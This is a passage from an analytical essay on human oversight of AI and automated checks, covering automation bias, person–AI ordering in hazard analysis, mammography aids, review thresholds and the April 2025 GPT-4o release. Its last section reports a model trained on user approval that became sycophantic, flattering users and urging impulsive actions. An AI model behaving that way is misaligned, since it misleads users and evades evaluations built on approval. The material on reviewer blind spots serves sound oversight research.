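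Attention also drifts when people monitor something for a long time and little happens. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and concluded that wandering attention was the main reason people missed rare targets. This is hard to explain by a change of threshold alone. The remedies also differ, because a break might restore attention without changing what a person expects to find. Adding people to a watch can also increase errors. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

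Sorting referrals with the X-ray model gives readers one queue in which cancers are rarer. By the Manchester estimates, 1% of the unsorted referrals show cancer. After sorting, the flagged queue has 132 cancers in 2,987 images (4.4%), and the other queue has six in 10,815 (about one in 1,800). The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a search game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Radiologists are trained and look for many conditions besides cancer, so the game's figures don't apply directly to them. But the network can't assume that readers are equally accurate on both queues.

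### Confirmation bias in safety cases

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes writing one as an example of motivated reasoning, in which developers may set out to show that a system is safe instead of asking whether it is. External reviewers are a good defence against this, but Bloomfield and Rushby observe that they typically take part only occasionally, and mostly near the end. By then, the team may have spent months interpreting ambiguous results in the system's favour.

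The closest measured evidence comes from software testing. According to *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of earlier research, testers tend to design and run more tests that confirm a program's expected behaviour than tests that could make it fail, and this bias leads to more defects in released software. A team that trusts the X-ray model might likewise test it mostly on clear, well-positioned images. It is still unclear how strongly the bias affects people who review safety cases.

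Bloomfield and Rushby recommend searching for defeaters throughout the work and documenting the search. They also propose writing a counter-case, an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. Someone writing a counter-case for the X-ray network would argue that more than 5% of the X-rays that show lung cancer wait longer than five days, and so would have a reason to look for summer staff shortages and weeks with too many false alarms. These methods don't seem to be widely used. Among the practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), five had experience of interrogating an argument's structure, some only informally, and at most two had used Assurance 2.0.

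### Expert disagreement

Assessors would still disagree even if they were unbiased. Two experts scored GPT-4's defeaters for the cruise control case, and Rohlinger and colleagues found that their agreement was weakest, no better than chance, on why each flaw mattered. The experts gave similar numbers of top scores (55 and 50 out of 75), but often to different defeaters. They agreed moderately well on where the flaws lay, so they disagreed mainly about importance.

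Some of this may be the legitimate disagreement that Siddique describes, but careless or inconsistent scoring would look the same in the figures. An organisation could tell them apart by asking each expert to score the same items again a month later, since real differences in viewpoint should reappear more reliably than random variation. One assessor's verdict may depend heavily on who the assessor was, as the low agreement between researchers in TASTE also suggests.

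### Remedies for individual reviewers

Teaching people about automation bias reduces some errors. In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students the flying task, alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, some that they had to, and some learned about both kinds of error and how to avoid them. The groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, respectively. Only learning about the errors made a significant difference, and those students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The training had no effect on errors of omission. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside each instruction reduced either kind of error. The students did the task straight after the training, so the experiment didn't measure how long the benefit lasts.

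Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Those who could consult ChatGPT advice containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could consult error-free advice. Every participant had taken the training, so the trial did not test whether physicians would have done even worse without it.

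A warning about the specific case may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case. With these warnings on screen, they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings came from three other language models, so if all three share an error, a green light could make the reviewer even less likely to catch it.

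Evidence that accountability makes people more careful is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing it on airline pilots in a simulator had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. Requiring assessors to sign a safety case therefore may not make them read it more carefully.

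An assessor's memory of the review isn't good evidence of what they checked, either. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. Afterwards, they wrote that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. They also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not appeared. A log of which files an assessor opened would be more reliable than a questionnaire, although it can't show what the assessor understood.

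Overall agreement among the TASTE researchers did not improve after discussion, although structured elicitation, such as the Delphi exercise, might be expected to reduce disagreement. A test of accuracy would need questions with known answers.

The most promising way to help assessors detect rare targets is to show them targets more often. Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with known targets and feedback to 250 ordinary ones raised detection in the ordinary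 displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In breast screening, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen each image.

The benefit also depends on which targets people practise on. When Becker and colleagues had students search for two different letters, detection improved mainly for the one that appeared more often in the added displays. An organisation could plant known flaws in the safety cases that its assessors review, much as airports project images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. If the letter results carry over to written arguments, assessors who practise on missing citations would get better at finding those, but not much better at noticing a missing hazard.

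## How the order of work between person and machine changes the result

An organisation can also protect an assessor's judgement by changing when the assessor sees a tool's output. Reading a tool's hazard list first may narrow an engineer's own search, whereas reading it last may fill gaps in that search. Siddique gives formulas for four ways of dividing a hazard analysis between a person and an AI. By these formulas, the final analysis can contain 68% or 90% of the real safety issues with the same AI, depending on how the work is divided.

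### Four arrangements and their formulas

Let *h* be the probability that a person working alone finds a given safety issue, and *a* the probability that the AI working alone finds it. Siddique sets *h* at 0.85 and *a* at 0.65. *Q* is the expected share of all real issues that reaches the final analysis.

In draft-then-review, the AI writes the first analysis, and *k* people check and extend it. Siddique describes this as the dominant pattern in practice. The formula is

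*Q* = *a* + (1 − *a*)[1 − (1 − *αγh*)ᵏ].

The reviewers keep everything the AI found and may add issues that it missed. But reading the AI's list reduces their ability to find those issues to a fraction *α*, the product of three factors. The list frames the problem, so reviewers consider only 80% of the possible failures. They spend only 30% of their effort on new issues, because checking the list takes the rest. They also keep only 70% of their own findings that aren't on the AI's list. So *α* = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168. Managers who see how fast the AI works also cut the analysis time by 40%, so *γ* = 0.6. With one reviewer, *Q* = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.68.

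In independent work, *k* people and the AI each analyse the system without seeing the others' results, and a lead analyst merges the lists:

*Q* = 1 − *ρs* − (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *h*)ᵏ(1 − *a*).

Here *ρ* = 0.3 is the weight given to blind spots that everyone shares, and *s* = 0.4 is the chance that such a blind spot hides the issue. With three people, *Q* = 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35 = 0.88.

In clerical help, people do all the safety reasoning, and the AI formats tables, fills in templates and cross-references standards:

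*Q* = *h*(1 − *εδ*).

The risk is that a task that looks clerical turns out to involve safety reasoning. This happens with probability *ε* = 0.03 and affects a share *δ* = 0.5 of the issues, so *Q* = 0.85 × 0.985 = 0.84. The benefit is that an engineer gains time and could search for longer.

In person-first work, someone completes an analysis alone and then asks the AI to look for gaps:

*Q* = *h* + (1 − *h*)*η*(1 − *r*)*a*.

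The person accepts a share *η* = 0.7 of the AI's valid suggestions. The factor *r* = 0.3 stands for reverse anchoring, in which the AI follows the person's view of the system and explores less. The result is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.90.

All of Siddique's parameters are illustrative, not measured.

### Checking the formulas

Siddique says that draft-then-review does no harm if the AI can find at least 74% of issues by itself. The formula gives a higher threshold. For one reviewer, *Q* is at least *h* only if

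*a* ≥ *h*(1 − *αγ*)/(1 − *αγh*) = 0.764/0.914 ≈ 0.84.

An AI that found 74% would bring the result to only 76%. The true threshold is close to the person's own 85%, because a reviewer who has lost 90% of their searching ability adds very little.

The comparison between draft-then-review and independent work is also uneven, because the first figure is for one reviewer and the second is for three people. Using three reviewers would raise the draft-then-review figure from 0.68 to 0.73. Removing the AI from independent work would lower that figure only from 0.879 to 0.878, so almost all of its advantage over a single person comes from the extra people.

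With one person, the formula for independent work gives 0.84, just below the 0.85 for that person alone. This can't be right, because the merged list includes everything the person found. The error arises because Siddique subtracts 12 points for shared blind spots from the team's result but not from the lone person's. With the same subtraction, the lone person would score 0.775, and adding an independent AI would raise the score by about seven points.

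Only the draft-then-review formula includes a time cut, although Siddique acknowledges that managers may also reduce the time allowed for the other arrangements. The table removes that difference by applying the formulas to the same person, first with full time and then with 40% less.

| Arrangement | Siddique's figure | One person, full time | One person, 40% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
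| Draft-then-review | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Independent work | 0.88 (three people) | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Clerical help | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Person-first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

If the person's time is cut by the same amount, person-first work is no better than draft-then-review, and it falls below the unhurried person's 0.85 once the cut exceeds about 8%. These figures are probably too pessimistic. They assume that ability falls in proportion to time, but an engineer may well find the most obvious hazards in the first few hours. Still, person-first work needs someone to make sure that the time for the first pass isn't cut.

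A larger omission is that *Q* counts only real issues, so an AI that listed every conceivable failure would score 1.0. The formulas leave out the time engineers would spend sorting through that list. Merging full lists could take a lot of time, because most of the scenarios were invalid in the evaluation of language models that Siddique cites.

Two conclusions still hold. First, draft-then-review does badly when the AI is clearly weaker than the person and its list suppresses most of the person's own search. With *a* at 0.65, a single reviewer would have to retain about 67% of their searching ability to reach 0.85, and Siddique assumes 10%. Second, the AI's list can't impair people's own search if they finish it before seeing the list. The ranking of person-first above independent work no longer holds. If we ignore blind spots and assume that people accept 70% of the AI's valid findings either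 way, independent work scores 0.92 and person-first 0.90, because in independent work the AI never sees the person's list and so can't anchor on it.

### When a pair beats its better member

Suppose a person and a machine answer the same yes-or-no questions. Both are right on a share *b* of them, only the person is right on a share *p*, and only the machine is right on a share *m*. Working alone, the person would be right on a share *b* + *p* and the machine on a share *b* + *m*.

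When they agree, the pair gives the agreed answer. When they disagree, it keeps the person's right answers with probability *u* and the machine's with probability *v*, so it scores *b* + *up* + *vm*. If the machine is the better member, the pair beats it only when

*up* > (1 − *v*)*m*.

The left side is the share of questions on which the person corrects the machine, and the right side is the share on which the person wrongly overrules it. If the person is more accurate than the machine, the condition becomes *vm* > (1 − *u*)*p*. In either case, the weaker member must be right on some questions that the stronger one gets wrong, and the pair must gain more right answers from the weaker member than it loses from the stronger one.

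*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people with AI advice outperformed both people alone and the AI alone in one task but not the other. When classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and people with the AI's advice scored 90%. When looking for fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI again scored 73%, and the combination scored 69%.

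If the person and the AI made their errors independently, the pair chose the right answer in about 86% of their disagreements in the bird task, compared with 61% if they had always kept the person's answer. In the hotel task, under the same assumption, they chose correctly in about 60% of disagreements, compared with 69% if they had always taken the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

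Their meta-analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation.

| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against its better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
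| The same, where the person was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choosing among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better alone. The first row may be too favourable, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in it. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

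Results varied widely between the experiments behind these averages, and the AI systems are now several years old. Hazard analysis is an open-ended task, and the results for such tasks were more encouraging but less certain, because they rest on only 34 effect sizes. Signing off a safety case is closer to choosing among set options. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the meta-analysis contains little evidence on other arrangements. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

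The typical experiment also gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. With this feedback, combined performance relative to the better of the person or the AI alone was higher by 0.34, but the interval, −0.01 to 0.69, includes zero. The difference was 0.60 where the AI also explained its answers. No experiment varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain these results. If feedback is the cause, safety assessors are at a disadvantage because they seldom learn whether their judgements were correct.

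### Computer prompts in mammography

Merging two hazard lists avoids many of these disagreements. If the lead analyst keeps every real hazard, the merged list misses only what both members missed. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give the probability of this for a person and a machine that search separately:

P(both miss) = P(person misses) × P(machine misses) + covariance.

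As with pairs of automated checks, the misses of the person and the machine overlap more when the same cases are hard for both, which makes the covariance positive. This model was developed for breast screening, where a computer-aided detection tool marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for tests.

Data from a British trial suggest that the covariance was positive. In the trial, 50 readers each examined 180 mammograms, 60 of them with cancer, both with and without the tool's marks. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, called a cancer difficult if at least half of the readers missed it without the tool. The tool correctly marked 37 of the 45 easy cancers but only four of the 15 difficult ones. Without the tool, the 44 less skilled readers caught 90%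 of the easy cancers and 29% of the difficult ones.

These figures imply that one such reader and the tool would both miss about 14% of the cancers, compared with 8% if they missed cancers independently, so the tool helped less with the cancers that readers tended to miss. The percentages are approximate because the paper elsewhere counts 45 correctly marked cancers instead of 41.

A person who sees the machine's output no longer searches separately, so Strigini and colleagues also model the reader's miss rate as

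P(reader misses) = P(reader misses | tool correct) + P(tool misses) × *t*,

where *t* is how much more often the reader misses a cancer when the tool misses it too. In their worked example, which uses realistic but invented values, 90% of cancers are easy and the reader misses 18.9% overall. Making the tool ten times less likely to miss easy cancers lowers this only to 18.7%, because readers do almost as well on easy cancers without its help. The same improvement on the difficult 10% lowers it to 17.1%. Even a perfect tool would leave 16.6%, since readers sometimes dismiss a cancer that the tool has marked.

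#### What happens when the tool misses

*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) measured how a computer-aided detection (CAD) tool's misses affected people reading mammograms. The study used 60 cases selected for this purpose, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the tool had missed. Twenty readers saw the cases with the tool's output, and 19 others saw them without it.

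| Tool's output on the cancer | Recalled by readers with the tool | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mark (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Marks only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| No marks at all (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |

The readers with the tool also recalled fewer healthy patients (10% against 14%), though that difference could be due to chance. In signal detection terms, the averages correspond to a higher threshold for recall (*c* of about 0.62 against 0.31) and slightly less ability to tell cancers from healthy cases (*d′* of about 1.3 against 1.5). Alberdi and colleagues suspect that readers took the absence of marks as reassurance, although the tool's makers designed it only to draw attention to suspicious areas.

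The researchers didn't assign readers to the two groups at random, and the tool missed far more cancers than it would in a clinic. The experiment provides evidence about what happens when a tool misses a cancer, but not about whether the tool does more harm than good overall. Another study, reported by Patient Care, found a smaller effect in the same direction. Doctors identified 37.4% of the cancers the computer didn't mark when they worked without it and 30.1% when they worked with it, while their results on marked cancers barely changed.

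These figures allow a rough check on Siddique's assumption that a reviewer retains only 10% of their searching ability. Of the 20 cancers that the tool missed, readers with the tool caught about 39% and readers without it caught 57%, so those with the tool retained about 68% of their ability. The same calculation gives about 80% for the figures in Patient Care, 46% for the nine wholly unmarked cancers, and about 61% for the events that the aid failed to announce in Skitka's flying task.

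For this range of 46% to 80%, the formula gives draft-then-review a result between 0.79 and 0.89, which could be worse or better than the 0.85 for a person working alone. The loss could be greater in hazard analysis, because the search is open-ended and a long list takes time to check. But the existing measurements don't support a fall to 0.68.

#### Different effects on different readers

The original analysis of the British trial found that the tool had no significant average effect on the share of cancers that readers caught. Povyakalo and colleagues found that this average combined effects in opposite directions. With the tool, the 44 less skilled readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the easy cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six most skilled readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones (3.4 to 25.7).

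They defined the groups after looking at the data and had only six readers, so the second result needs confirmation. If it holds, an organisation that tests a drafting tool on junior engineers and routine hazards could see a small benefit and miss that the tool worsens its best people's work on the hardest cases.

### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

The experimenters told readers in both mammography experiments to read the films as usual before looking at the tool's output. Strigini and colleagues point out that nothing in such a set-up ensures that readers follow this order. Software can enforce it by hiding the machine's answer until the person has recorded their own. A small mammography study described in AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* suggested that this could help.

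In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of the order of work on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's answers, and could then revise it.

Those who committed first were less likely than the others to report a finding that the AI had flagged (65% against 71%). On the findings where experts usually agree, they were more accurate than the others when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). Overall accuracy was 90% for those who committed first, 91% for the others and 94% for the AI alone. The experiment was too small to detect differences of this size reliably.

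The radiologists who committed first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and only 5% of those where they and the AI disagreed. In the notation for pairs, committing first seems to raise *u*, the chance that the pair keeps the person's right answer, and lower *v*, the chance that it keeps the machine's. It should therefore help most when the person is the stronger of the two, or when following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice. Of the earlier experiments with lay participants that Fogliato and colleagues summarise, one found less reliance on wrong advice, one found marginal gains in accuracy, and one found no difference.

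When the machine outperforms the person at a task, the person may do just as well reading its answer first as working alone first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US physicians to consult a customised GPT-4 before or after answering difficult diagnostic cases. The AI alone scored 87%, while the physicians' answers before any AI help averaged 75%. Physicians who consulted the AI first averaged 85%, and those who consulted it second averaged 82%, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

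The trial also provides evidence for reverse anchoring. When the physician went first, the AI received the physician's answers with the case and was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. In 29 matched cases where the AI went first, its list included all three diagnoses from a physician's unaided answer only 3% of the time. A simple precaution would be to run the AI in a separate session that doesn't contain the person's answer, so that the two work independently.

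People may also reject good suggestions after committing to their own answer. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists. One group answered each case, saw GPT-5's suggestion and could then revise its answers. The share of answers with the right diagnosis among the top three rose from 25.4% to 57.5%, but GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. Participants corrected only 85 (48%) of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 had the right diagnosis. Only one of their 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

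Siddique assumes that people accept 70% of the AI's valid suggestions. Using 48% instead lowers the result for person-first work only from 0.90 to 0.88, because in that formula the person has already found most of the issues. A change in the first pass would matter more. Before seeing any suggestions, participants who knew they would get GPT-5's help scored 25.4%, while the group without AI scored 37.2%. Those expecting help may have put less effort into an answer they expected to revise, although the trial wasn't designed to test this. If an engineer's first pass weakened in the same proportion, Siddique's formula would give 0.71.

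Other evidence favours considering the human and machine assessments together. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when they and the AI worked in sequence. This finding is hard to apply to hazard analysis without knowing whether the clinician or the AI went first in each sequence, and which of them was stronger.

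An organisation also cannot assume that a second look will help when the reviewer is a language model. In the pilot study by Liu and Gao, a model that reconsidered its verdicts using facts from a static analyser did no better than it did with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Of the seven verdicts it changed, five became false alarms about correctly patched functions.

For the hazard analysis of version 8, the X-ray supplier could give an engineer a fixed block of time to complete and record a list of hazards, while a language model works from the same documents in a separate session. A second engineer would then merge the lists and record why any item was dropped. This prevents the lists from influencing each other, but it takes more hours than reviewing a draft, and no controlled study has shown that it finds more hazards in safety engineering. A fair test would give every arrangement the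 same number of people and hours, plant known hazards in the documents, and count both false and real findings.

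## Sending cases to a reviewer and settling disagreements

The X-ray supplier could afford a second engineer for a hazard analysis that it repeats four times a year. A hospital network that reads thousands of X-rays a week can't give each one a second reader, so it has to choose which ones get one. Usually, software scores every case and sends those above a threshold to a person. The threshold therefore determines which cases people see and how long they spend on each.

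### What a threshold costs

Suppose staff in the imaginary network read 10,000 X-rays a week and 10 of the readings are dangerously wrong, for example because the report overlooks a tumour. An automated check compares each report with its image and sends suspicious reports to a second radiologist. It catches 95% of the dangerous errors and wrongly flags 2% of the other readings.

In an average week, the check flags 9.5 of the 10 wrong readings and about 200 of the 9,990 sound ones. Only 4.5% of these 209 flags are correct. The check misses one wrong reading every two weeks on average. Reviewing the flags takes about 21 hours a week, at six minutes each.

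The second radiologist also has to recognise the error. If reviewers confirm 80% of the errors the check flags, the network corrects 7.6 of the 10 wrong readings each week, and overall sensitivity falls to 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%. Reviewers dismiss the other 1.9 flagged errors, nearly four times as many as the check misses.

The next table moves the threshold. It assumes that the scores of wrong and sound readings follow two bell curves of equal width.

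| Sensitivity of the check | False-alarm rate | Flags a week | Share of flags that are real | Hours of review | Errors the check misses a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% | 29 | 27% | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.8% | 87 | 10% | 9 | 1 |
| 95% | 2% | 209 | 4.5% | 21 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 8.5% | 858 | 1.2% | 86 | 0.1 |

Going from 90% to 95% takes about 24 hours of review for each extra error flagged, and going from 95% to 99% takes about 160 hours. The Manchester clinicians faced the same trade-off when they chose how many findings should raise a flag. In breast screening, Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues used a score to remove mammograms that were unlikely to show cancer. People have to decide whether the result is acceptable, since a low threshold saved 17% of the reading work but removed 1% of the examinations with cancer, according to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging*.

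A lower threshold may not help, because people catch a smaller share of problems when problems are rarer, and at 99% only one flag in 87 is real. If reviewers confirmed less than about 77% of the real flags instead of 80%, the network would correct fewer errors than before, with four times the work.

Giving the dismissed flags to another radiologist looks like a better use of time. There are about 202 a week, including the 1.9 real errors. A radiologist who confirmed 80% of those errors would recover 1.5 of them in 20 hours and raise overall sensitivity to 91%. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because an error that one reader dismisses is likely to be hard for the next to recognize.

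### Why people must also sample unflagged cases

The network can learn from reviewing flags how many are real, but not how many errors the check missed. If 19 readings a week were wrong instead of 10, and the check caught only half of them, it would still send reviewers 9.5 real errors and about 200 false alarms. The reviewers' queue would look the same, but the check would miss 9.5 errors a week instead of 0.5.

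To tell the two situations apart, someone has to read a random sample of unflagged cases. If a share *p* of all unflagged cases are wrong, the chance that *n* sampled cases are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *n* ≈ 3/*p* (the rule of three). Finding about 3,100 sampled cases all correct would be enough to reject the worse situation, in which about one unflagged case in 1,030 is wrong. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 are wrong requires 30,000 sampled cases, all of them correct. Reading them would take 3,000 hours, or almost three years at 21 hours a week.

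Even a check that works as specified would probably fail this test. With 0.5 errors among 9,791 unflagged readings, the true rate is about 1 in 19,600, and a sample of 30,000 would contain no errors only 22% of the time. After one error, the network would need about 47,000 cases in total to support the same claim. The calculation also assumes that whoever reads the sample notices every error. If they notice only 80%, the required sample rises from 30,000 to 37,500.

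The network could spend part of this effort on readings that scored just below the threshold, where errors are probably more common. The rest of the sample has to be random, because the check may give very low scores to the kinds of error it can't detect. Records of later cancer diagnoses reveal missed errors with less work, but they arrive late.

### MASAI: one reader or two

MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial mentioned earlier, tested score-based routing on patients. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in the AI-supported group, examinations with a low or intermediate risk score went to one radiologist and those with a high score went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

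*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That makes 1.1 readings per examination instead of two, or 45% fewer, which is close to the 44.2% reduction in reading workload reported in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The same review gives the ratio of cancers found as 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51), with no significant increase in false positives.

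Even with a higher detection rate, single reading could miss dangerous cancers that two readers would have caught. The study's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are those that screening doesn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is compatible with about a third fewer interval cancers or 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the upper limit of 18% just met their criterion.

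Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the extra cancers found at screening (1.4 per 1,000) rather than the drop in interval cancers (0.2 per 1,000). Some of the extra cancers may just have been found earlier, and some might never have caused harm.

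The trial is valuable for a safety case because it tested the whole arrangement of score, routing and readers against the existing one, and counted harms that both the software and the readers had missed. Few safety cases have evidence of this kind. But the trial can't separate the effect of routing from that of the marks on the images. A radiologist also read every examination, so the trial provides no evidence that low-scoring cases can safely be left unread.

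Another limit is how long the results took. The interval-cancer results appeared in January 2026, but the trial enrolled its last participants in December 2022. A supplier that retrains its model every quarter would have released a dozen versions in that time. A fault in a widely used system can also affect all its users at once, whereas a missed cancer affects one woman. MASAI is good evidence that a score can direct scarce human attention without losing accuracy, but its percentages don't transfer to the review of software or safety arguments.

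Even within breast screening, results are hard to combine. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI with two other studies, from Sweden and Korea, but advises against using the pooled figure because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

### When output grows faster than review

The number of flags rises with the number of readings. If the network's volume doubled to 20,000 readings a week, the same threshold would produce about 419 flags and 42 hours of review. If the second radiologist had only 25 hours a week, enough for 250 flags, the backlog would grow by about 169 flags every week.

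The network could raise the threshold until only 250 readings are above it. On the same bell-curve assumption, the check's sensitivity would fall from 95% to about 92%. Output would double, but the check's misses would triple from 0.5 to 1.5 a week, even though the software and the radiologist were as good as before.

The practitioners whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed in March and April 2026 described this kind of pressure. A development lead at an aviation planning company said that AI generates 22% of its production code. The lead also described an "8 out of 10 correct" problem, where most outputs are right but nobody knows which ones are wrong. Without a score that separates the right outputs from the wrong ones, reviewers have to check all ten. A software architect working on driver assistance said that assurance methods are two, three or four steps behind deployment. The architect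 now plans to collect evidence over the next four or five releases instead of verifying one release at a time.

Bosch and colleagues also cite Xu and colleagues (2025) to support the claim that AI generates work faster than people can review it. The interviews suggest the same, but provide no measurements of either speed. Better tools reduce the share of work that people must review, but once that share stops falling, the amount of reviewing grows with output. If people still have to review about half of a tool's answers, as in *The Checking Problem*, twice as many answers will take twice as much reviewing. An organisation that can't add reviewers can hold back output until its existing reviewers catch up, but it then loses some of the speed that automation was meant to provide.

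### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Automated results can also conflict with human reviewers' judgement of a whole release. This happened at OpenAI in April 2025 with an update to GPT‑4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before launching a new version of a model. Offline evaluations scored the model on sets of test questions. Experts talked to it in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Finally, in an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and the company compared their ratings and usage with those of other users.

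The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no launch evaluation measured sycophancy. OpenAI considered withholding the update based only on the testers' subjective doubts, but decided to launch it because of the positive signals from users.

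The rollout, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call", began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

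Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. It also reports that management approved the release anyway because users returned to this version more often.

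The user tests were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then judged it by measures of approval. The model could be expected to score well whether or not it had become sycophantic. The testers' doubt was therefore an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt that the favourable results supported the conclusion drawn from them.

Willison (2025) considers the biggest mistake to be letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That is a fair criticism of this launch, but one failure can't show how much weight testers' impressions deserve in general. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its account gives no figure for how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If testers had doubts about most updates, letting any doubt block a launch would block most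 launches.

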